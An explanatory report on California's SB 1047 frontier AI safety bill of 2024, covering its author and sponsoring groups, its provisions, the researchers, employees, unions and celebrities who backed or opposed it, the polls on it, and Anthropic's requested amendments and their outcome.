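# Who sponsored and backed California SB 1047, the 2024 frontier AI safety bill

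## What SB 1047 proposed, who wrote it and who sponsored it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons attacks. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, backed it from its introduction, and the AI company Anthropic gave it qualified support near the end. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as Kohler recounted in *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor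 Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### Author and sponsor

In California, the author of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. The sponsor is whoever develops the bill and argues for its passage, in practice usually an outside organisation. Both definitions come from the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, under which a legislator can also be a sponsor. In Congress, the sponsor is the lawmaker whose name is on the bill, as Micheli explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (2024).

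National databases and news reports often use "sponsor" in the congressional sense when describing California bills. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2024) lists Wiener as the primary sponsor of SB 1047 and three other senators as cosponsors, but doesn't mention the advocacy groups. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, a report by the security industry body ASIS International, also describes Wiener as the bill's sponsor. Readers who rely on such pages will miss the three groups that sponsored the bill in the Californian sense.

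Outside groups routinely sponsor bills in California. Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*, examined the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of bills introduced, and more than 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. Sponsors often write the talking points, lead the testimony at hearings and work to get the bill passed, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. A lobbyist may even write an entire bill and then find a legislator to introduce it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019). Disclosure is uneven, and everyone KQED interviewed for *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* agreed that the public count is too low. Wiener's office did disclose SB 1047's sponsors, naming the three groups when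 it announced the bill.

### The bill as passed

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which went to the governor, covered very few models. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on additional data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

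The developer's duties all turned on the idea of critical harm. The bill counted four kinds, where a covered model caused the harm or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
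- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions, its tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for such things as trade secrets, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess it again and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk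 of critical harm remained. The developer had to take reasonable care, and a court deciding whether it had done so could compare its protocol with those of others building comparably powerful models.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to halt training and shut down the models and derivatives it controlled. This requirement was nicknamed the "kill switch", but it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running.

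From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and companies running large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

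The bill's whistleblower protections applied more broadly than its other provisions. They covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as staff. An employee could report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner even if it was too small to be a covered model and the employer had broken no law. The bill also required developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

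Enforcement fell mainly to the attorney general, who could bring a civil action over any violation. An employee harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules could also ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The large fines applied only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million, which is not much for a company able to spend $100 million on a single training run. The attorney general could also seek damages or an injunction, and the bill did not require harm before an injunction could be granted.

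The enrolled text of the bill called for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups, and to report to the legislature by the start of 2026. This part would take effect only if a budget act funded it. Summaries of the bill often wrongly say that it created the cluster itself.

### Wiener's authorship

Wiener first proposed the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill, which states what a legislator plans to do and leaves the binding rules for later. He introduced those rules in SB 1047 on 7 February 2024.

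Senator Scott Wiener gave his reasons for the bill in his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that over the previous decade governments had let new technology grow unchecked without evaluating or understanding the risks, and that AI offered a chance to apply the lesson. His office added that Congress was paralysed and that President Biden's executive order on AI might not last. Wiener said he still preferred federal action, and Kohler notes that Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal law that overrode his own.

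The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), gives Wiener's reasons for starting the bill at 10^26 operations, a number he took from Biden's order. The largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, so he thought it prudent to begin mandatory testing with the next generation. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that any such number would be obsolete within a year, and that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The committee's staff defended the general approach but called some of the definitions unclear, and Wiener agreed to keep working on them.

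Senator Scott Wiener's coauthors were all Democrats. In mid-April the bill's printed text listed Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern, and by 5 June the Legislature had added Senator Susan Rubio. In California, coauthorship usually signals support for a bill, so it isn't evidence that the three helped write this one.

### The three sponsors

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit whose director was Dan Hendrycks. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, spoke for the Action Fund when Wiener announced the bill. Of the three sponsors, it had the most direct interest in catastrophic risk. In 2023 the Center organised a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Its letter to the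 Senate committee quoted both that statement and METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of leading models and concluded that it was no longer obvious that more capable systems would be unable to cause catastrophic harm.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the senators that the bill addressed imaginary threats. Committee staff answered this major objection by pointing to the industry leaders who had signed the earlier statement from the Center, one of the bill's sponsors.

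Sneha Revanur, founder and president of the youth organisation Encode Justice, presented the bill as protection for her generation and welcomed the part young people had played in it. In its letter, the group said developers would have to test a model before release, secure it against hackers, restrict dangerous uses and keep monitoring it afterwards, and that leading companies already did much of this. The group also stressed that the bill put no burden on smaller startups or on businesses and academics who only used AI tools.

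Economic Security California's case for the bill centered on competition in the AI market. Its parent network, the Economic Security Project, was best known for guaranteed-income pilots and campaigns against monopolies. The Economic Security Project (2024) launched the California affiliate on 30 January, eight days before Wiener introduced SB 1047, with Teri Olle as director and AI already on its agenda for the year. In her February statement, Olle said little about catastrophe. She welcomed CalCompute and described an AI market dominated by a handful of companies. In a longer letter to the Senate committee, the group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models while also owning businesses that competed with their customers. It wanted the bill to force fair and open pricing.

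The name of this third sponsor varies between documents. Wiener's office called it Economic Security California. The Senate committee's analysis has "Economic Security California Action" on its first page and "Economic Security Project Action" in the list of supporters at the end. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used "Economic Security California Action" in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). CalMatters notes in its entry for *Economic Security Project Action*, which links several of these variants, that state records have no standard way of writing an organisation's name.

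The legal entity appears to be Economic Security Project Action Inc, the name on the tax filings in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* and on the federal campaign-finance record in the FEC's *ECONOMIC SECURITY PROJECT ACTION INC*. The tax filings list Olle as an employee with the title of director of Economic Security California, so the Californian names look like labels for the group's state operation. A sister charity with nearly the same name, listed separately in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*, can take tax-deductible donations, which the Action organisation cannot.

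Its filings are also the closest thing to a disclosure of money spent on the bill. Economic Security Project Action spent $3.6 million in 2024, up from $1.7 million in 2023. Its share of Olle's salary rose from 40% to 60% over the same period, with related organisations paying the rest. These increases are consistent with heavier political work in 2024, but the group also campaigned on taxes, guaranteed income and monopolies, both in California and nationally, and the totals do not separate out SB 1047.

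By early April, the Senate committee had listed 38 supporters besides the sponsors. Most were AI safety research groups, small technology companies or investors. The committee's summary mentions support from "labor organizations", but its list contains only one, a district council of iron workers. Nine organizations opposed the bill, nearly all of them trade associations. The early coalition was fairly narrow, with much of it coming from people who already worked on AI risk.

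Legislative staff were sympathetic to the bill. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, released the committee's analysis before the June hearing. The analysis rejected the idea that the requirements were onerous and described basic risk assessment as the least Californians should expect of the industry.

### Who wrote which clause

As formal sponsors, the three groups took public responsibility for the bill and worked for its passage, but their sponsorship does not show who wrote which parts. Lawyers in the state's Office of Legislative Counsel draft every bill and amendment, whoever supplies the idea. SB 1047 went through ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August 2024, according to the dates on the printed bill and in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

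A few clauses can be traced to their source, which was not always a sponsor. Senate Judiciary Committee staff worked out the definition of artificial intelligence with Wiener and others, and it survived almost unchanged into the final text. Economic Security California had argued for the pricing rules in its letter, and they were still in the bill in June, but the enrolled text omits them. By then CalCompute, the group's other cause, had shrunk to a plan that depended on future funding. The group still supported the bill, and on 18 September Economic Security Project Action was publicising a poll favourable to it as Newsom weighed his decision.

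Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. When the company launched publicly in July 2024, critics of SB 1047 charged that he stood to gain from the bill, because a law that made developers pay for outside audits would bring business to firms like his. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and announced that he would stay on as an unpaid adviser. He told TechCrunch that he had divested to send a clear signal, and he challenged the wealthy venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

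The charge had some substance while he held the shares, since compulsory testing would probably have enlarged the market for testing tools, whether or not Gray Swan ever audited anyone. The charge is much weaker as an explanation of where the audit clause came from. The March version of the bill called for third-party audits only "as appropriate". The Senate committee's staff suggested making them compulsory, citing a request from the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group. The Assembly committee then added a requirement in its June amendments, to begin in 2028, and the final text brought the date forward to 2026. The Action Fund may have pressed for the same thing in private, but the committee papers credit the proposal to others.

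## Researchers, AI company employees and the public: what letters and polls show

### Bengio, Hinton and the August letter

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first endorsed SB 1047 in short statements that Senator Scott Wiener's office released with the bill in February 2024. Hinton said that when he was training a forerunner of today's chatbots forty years earlier, nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He was still enthusiastic about AI's uses in science and medicine, but wanted "legislation with real teeth" to deal with the risks. Bengio wrote that AI systems beyond a certain level of capability could endanger democracies and public safety, so developers should have to test them. He called the bill a major step toward the requirements he had been recommending to legislators, which suggests that he wanted more than it contained.

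On 7 August, three weeks before the Assembly vote, Bengio and Hinton set out their full argument in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They wrote it with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. The four warned Newsom and the leaders of both houses that people could misuse the next generation of models to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons. They thought the danger would grow as companies built agents that could take significant actions without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility of some catastrophes within years rather than decades. They gave no probabilities and cited no experiments, so the forecast rests largely on their authority.

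The professors called the bill the "bare minimum" because it would not require developers to get a licence or an agency's permission to train or release a model, and would let companies assess their own risks. It also would not impose strict liability, under which a developer would pay for a catastrophe however careful it had been. The professors remarked that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Their description of the bill was accurate except on self-assessment, since the June amendments had already made outside audits compulsory.

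Some investors dismissed the risks as science fiction. The professors replied that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for preventing them. This reply is weak, because a company pays for tests and auditors whether or not the danger is real. The professors were more persuasive in arguing that the burden was small. The bill applied only to the most expensive models, and large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same precautions. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had told TIME in June that no existing system would fall under the bill. A company couldn't escape the bill by moving its headquarters, because it covered anyone doing business in California.

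### The researchers who opposed it

Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, published her case against the bill in Fortune the day before the professors' letter. Li (2024) objected first that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer responsible too, and that no developer can predict every use. The bill's text supports Marcus's reply in *Dear Fei-Fei* that developers didn't have to predict every use, only to put reasonable safeguards in place against a few very serious harms named in the bill.

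Li's second objection was that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could delete. Li was wrong about this provision, because the shutdown requirement didn't cover downloaded copies, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out seven weeks earlier.

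A better argument about open models concerned the decision to release them. The June version of the bill required a developer to give reasonable assurance about "covered model derivatives" as well as the original model. These included copies that other people had fine-tuned using less computing power than the bill's threshold. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't stop a stranger from training the safeguards out of a copy, so its lawyers might well advise it not to publish. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the fear that companies like Meta would stop releasing such models, which many startups rely on because they can't afford to train their own.

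Wiener said that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported his argument that the bill had taken account of the open-source community's concerns, for example through the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. That threshold would have shifted responsibility away from Meta if another large company rebuilt Meta's model. It did little to address cases where someone removes a model's safeguards, which usually costs far less than $10 million.

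Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, accepted part of the objection. He said he had supported open source all his life but didn't think it was good in all circumstances. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could take the model back. He wrote that for open models far more advanced than those of 2024, complying with the bill would take more than a line in the terms of service. He therefore expected the bill to make some releases harder, and thought a democratic process should decide how much risk was acceptable. He and Li disagreed here about the value of open release, and no amendment could have resolved that entirely.

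Li also feared the bill would hurt universities, because students learn on open-weight models and academic projects could cross the threshold themselves if public funding ever caught up with private spending. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* points out that academics had no duties under the bill unless they trained very large and costly models, and Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold. Any near-term harm to universities would therefore have come through a shortage of open models, and depended on how companies like Meta reacted. Li's last complaint, that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, was correct. Wiener's office had said from the start that the bill wouldn't address all of AI's harms.

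Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, attacked the bill's design in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), published the day after the Assembly vote. He argued that the bill made the basic mistake of regulating a general-purpose technology instead of its applications. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he wrote, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to build a bomb. He therefore wanted legislators to regulate applications, such as the blender. He cited the Defiance Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes that the US Senate had passed in July, as a good example of this approach.

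The bill required developers to take precautions against unreasonable risk, not to guarantee safety. Bengio also pointed out that governments already require safety measures from makers of aircraft and medicines. Ng's principle works well for deepfakes and fake reviews, where the harm depends on how someone uses the output, and the bill didn't cover those. The principle works less well for biological weapons. Building one is already a crime, and people might die before anyone could enforce a rule against that use. A developer can at least test beforehand whether its model would help someone build one.

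Ng also thought the requirements were so ambiguous that companies would need many lawyers to comply, and that the cost would fall hardest on free software. He argued that fewer open models would mean less safety research, because academics use them to find flaws and propose fixes. Both concerns are reasonable. His suggestion that makers of proprietary models had lobbied for regulation to hold back their open competitors doesn't fit this bill well, since OpenAI and Google opposed it.

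Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He warned that the bill would kill open-source AI. In September, responding to Hinton's endorsement of a letter from AI company employees, he said that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*. He blamed inexperience, naïveté about how hard the next steps would be, and wild overestimates of their employers' lead. Inexperience can't explain Hinton's position, but LeCun's claim that the next steps would be hard did contradict the professors' warning of catastrophe within years.

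Several of these people had ties to the bill's supporters or opponents. LeCun's employer opposed the bill. TIME noted that Li's new $1 billion startup had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill. Fortune disclosed beneath Bengio's article that Wiener's office had helped arrange it.

The letters and articles can't show where most AI researchers stood. The sponsors eventually counted more than 70 academic supporters, while researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against the bill. Wiener's office cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, but a researcher could hold that view and still oppose the bill, as Li did.

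### Letters from AI company employees

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the first employee letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The letter was not about SB 1047. The signatories argued that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked for more openness and better protection for whistleblowers.

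The letter probably still influenced the bill. The Assembly committee's staff opened their June analysis with three paragraphs from it, and the committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), these were meant to help employees worried about a model that is dangerous but legal, because existing law mainly protected those who reported violations of state law.

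Two signers of that letter, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, then backed SB 1047 specifically. Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff, and both had resigned after losing trust in the company's approach to safety. On 23 August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and the legislative leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition to the bill. They wrote that the company had required them to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity. They also alleged that GPT-4 had gone into use in India before OpenAI's safety procedures allowed.

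OpenAI wanted Congress to act instead of California. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful rules, and that if it ever did, it could override state law. They also contrasted OpenAI's opposition with chief executive Sam Altman's public calls for regulation. Their letter is first-hand evidence about OpenAI, but they had no more inside knowledge of how the bill would affect the industry than other informed observers did.

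The largest employee letter reached Newsom on 9 September, after the legislature had passed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, and supported the bill as a step in that direction. The signers included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah; Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems; Rob Keele, head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI; and Hinton, as a former Google employee.

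Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives a lower total of 113 signers. It cites a San Francisco Standard breakdown in which 37 signers worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Tech.co also mentions anonymous signers but doesn't say how many.

So about a third of the signers publicly disagreed with their current employer. Most of the rest had already left such companies or worked at Anthropic or xAI, where signing carried less risk. The 37 are good evidence that some people with inside knowledge took the danger seriously enough to contradict their bosses, but they were a tiny fraction of the staff at those three companies. LeCun and at least one other Meta researcher opposed the bill. The other, a research scientist, signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, along with many startup founders and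 engineers.

### Unions, Hollywood and Elon Musk

In April the Senate committee listed one union among the bill's supporters. By the end of September, the Service Employees International Union, the food workers' union UFCW, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed them in a statement on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), along with the Latino Community Foundation and a few technology companies, including Notion. By the sponsors' count, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill.

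In its own letter to Newsom, the National Organization for Women predicted that California's safety standards would "change the world", according to Lovely (2024), in *One of California’s most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill*. More than 120 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and J. J. Abrams, signed another letter in September. They thanked Newsom for having just approved two bills restricting digital replicas of performers, then described SB 1047 as a measure to protect everyone rather than artists.

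The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley attributed the actors' interest in the bill to wider frustration with generative AI. He said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that the bill had "essentially nothing to do with things they care about". He may be right about some of them, although actors can worry about biological weapons too. Their endorsements gave the campaign political weight and publicity but added no technical knowledge.

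Musk backed the bill in late August. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, called his support a powerful endorsement at a critical moment. It was unexpected because Musk had previously insulted Wiener in public. Musk also owned xAI, which the bill would probably have regulated once its models grew large enough, so his support went against at least one of his commercial interests.

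### The polls

In their statement on the veto, the sponsors also counted "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition. The figure came from a May 2024 poll by David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Most of those voters were probably reacting to a description of the bill they had just heard. Polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, and by YouGov for the Economic Security Project also found clear majorities for the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it very differently in its own poll and found far less support.

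| Poll | Commissioned by | What the question described | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, California, May 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Safety tests before release, and reasonable safeguards if a system could shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons | 77% |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, California, late August 2024 | The institute itself | Safety tests, and liability if a model caused catastrophic harm and its developer had not taken precautions | About 70% |
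| YouGov, registered voters nationwide, after the bill passed | Economic Security Project | Almost the same text as Binder's, with a note that the legislature had passed the bill | 78% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 2024 | The Chamber itself | A new state agency, heavy fines on small startups, and companies leaving California | 28% |

Binder's question first mentioned the most powerful AI systems and then three disasters. Binder then told people that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" and that the attorney general could hold them accountable if they didn't. The question didn't mention any costs or opponents, and few people will reject reasonable safeguards against biological weapons.

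The Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and cited unnamed people who thought such rules would drive investment and jobs out of the state. Its question did not mention safety testing or catastrophe. Given that description, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. The bill did include a new agency until mid-August, but the claim about startups was misleading. Fines were capped at a share of a model's training cost, and few startups could afford to train a model expensive enough for a fine of that size.

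Results on the two questions differed by 49 points, though some of the gap may come from differences in timing and sampling. A pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different text to isolate the effect of wording. The YouGov result is still a useful check, because voters in other states had little reason to have followed a California bill. They heard almost the same description as Binder's respondents and gave almost the same answer.

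The Policy Institute used plainer language in its late August poll, which named SB 1047, mentioned both testing and liability, and offered "Not Sure" as an answer. Its three polls put support at about 59% in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August, each with a margin of error of four to five points. Support may have risen over the summer, since the July and late August ranges don't overlap. These are probably the best figures for opinion on the bill itself, though the institute wanted it to pass and its question also left out the costs.

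In August the Center for AI Safety, which supported the bill, also cited recent polling in its *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. In that polling, 82% of California voters supported the bill's "core provisions" and 66% didn't trust technology companies to put AI safety first on their own. The Center didn't name the pollster or give the sample size or question wording, so readers can't tell whether the increase from 77% to 82% reflects growing support or a different question.

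## Anthropic's qualified support and the August 2024 amendments

### The July letter

Anthropic probably did more to change SB 1047 than any other company the bill would have regulated. On 23 July 2024, the San Francisco company, which makes the Claude models, sent a letter requesting changes to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter took the formal position "support if amended" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic did not support the bill as written, but promised to do so if legislators made all its changes. It said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

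Anthropic largely agreed with the sponsors about the danger. It thought that AI systems would probably soon be able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to act destructively on their own, and that companies had too little incentive to prevent this. Its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stricter precautions as models become more dangerous, was much like the safety plan the bill required. After applying the policy to two major product launches, Anthropic considered it a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

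Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state seek large penalties from a company that fell short of the bill's requirements even if nothing had gone wrong. The July version required developers to test a model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, and to consider guidance that a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, had yet to write. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months on their policy, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic worried that an agency with no experience of building such models might require the wrong things.

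Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. Every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but could decide what went in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could punish a developer for having no protocol, or for ignoring or lying about the one it had, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that had materially contributed to the disaster, even if the disaster was an attack carried out by somebody else.

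The proposal made good use of what developers know about their own models, but it was weaker on companies that don't take the risk seriously. Anthropic thought its plan should appeal to "honest skeptics", who could choose, at their own risk, not to guard against dangers they didn't believe in. But the public would share that risk, and liability deters least in the worst cases because no company could fully compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack.

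Anthropic also had commercial interests in the outcome. Rules modelled on its own policy would have cost it relatively little. It asked legislators to drop the uniform pricing rules for computing and AI models, which it said had nothing to do with catastrophes, and the identity checks on large cloud customers, which it said duplicated federal requirements. Anthropic's backers included Amazon and Alphabet, both major cloud providers, as Nidumolu noted in *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, a Reuters report.

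### What changed in August

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, as the bill cleared Wicks's committee. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote that the amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its three most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would oversee the agency's work on the bill.

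Anthropic and others wanted the Division removed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had objected that companies would have to pay fees to fund it. The Markup reported that Wiener had already told an audience at Y Combinator, a startup incubator, that he was open to dropping the Division.

Startups had also campaigned against the bill's perjury penalty. More than 130 founders signed a Y Combinator letter warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Markup traced this claim to a rule against lying to the state about a model's design or testing. An honest failure to foresee misuse was never perjury, so removing the penalty addressed careful developers' fears more than any real threat to them. Existing law against filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied.

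Open-source developers gained most from the permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Only a person's own spending would count towards it, which mattered because someone who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Wiener also clarified that a developer was responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. He removed the uniform pricing rules, which startups and larger companies had objected to.

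The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, and courts have applied it for centuries. Brookings judged that the old wording had probably demanded more of developers, so the change likely reduced safety rigour and increased legal certainty.

The enrolled bill met five of the fifteen requests in Anthropic's letter, partly met six, and left four largely or wholly unmet. The count depends slightly on how one divides the requests.

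| Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four factors for the court | Adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Adopted |
| Drop perjury and criminal penalties | Neither remains | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the Division | Required, with full access for the attorney general | Adopted |
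| Make sure outsiders can test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | Pre-release duties don't apply to "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophe | Large fines require harm or an imminent threat, but any violation can lead to an injunction | Partly adopted |
| Abolish the Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | No Division, but the agency also issues guidance and binding audit rules | Partly adopted |
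| Relax the demand for exact, repeatable tests | Developers record tests before release rather than before training, but outsiders must still be able to repeat them | Partly adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a computing threshold | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | No mention of either, but a court can order any appropriate relief | Partly adopted |
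| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors can use the developer's complaints channel, but their workers keep their protection | Partly adopted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protection extends to reports about any dangerous model | Refused |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from critical harm, and drop the catch-all category | Catch-all kept; exemption only where duties conflict with a federal contract | Refused |
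| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |

The amendments only partly matched Anthropic's requests on fine-tuning and fines. The gap between Anthropic's proposed fine-tuning threshold and the bill's would have grown with the size of the model. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, Anthropic would have set the threshold at $100 million, ten times the bill's figure. Wiener restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalise a company that never published a protocol, but the enrolled bill allowed no large fine for that alone.

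### One attack under three sets of rules

Anthropic used a hypothetical terrorist attack to explain why developers should share liability. If a terrorist planned the attack on a laptop, courts would rightly not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to stop him. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help with destruction, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. The California Chamber of Commerce disagreed, arguing that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

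Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model and tests it carelessly. A terrorist then uses the model to make a biological weapon that kills hundreds of people.

| Version | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| July bill | The state could sue over the poor tests and seek a fine of up to $20 million. A court could order a shutdown or deletion of the model. | The state could sue the developer, judging its tests by the "reasonable assurance" standard. |
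| Anthropic's proposal | The state could do nothing if the company had published a protocol, followed it and described it honestly, unless catastrophe was imminent. | The developer would share liability if defects in its protocol had materially contributed. |
| Enrolled bill | The state could seek an injunction over the poor tests, but no large fine unless they created an imminent threat. | The state could seek up to $20 million in fines for a first violation, plus damages. The court would weigh the protocol, how well the company followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. |

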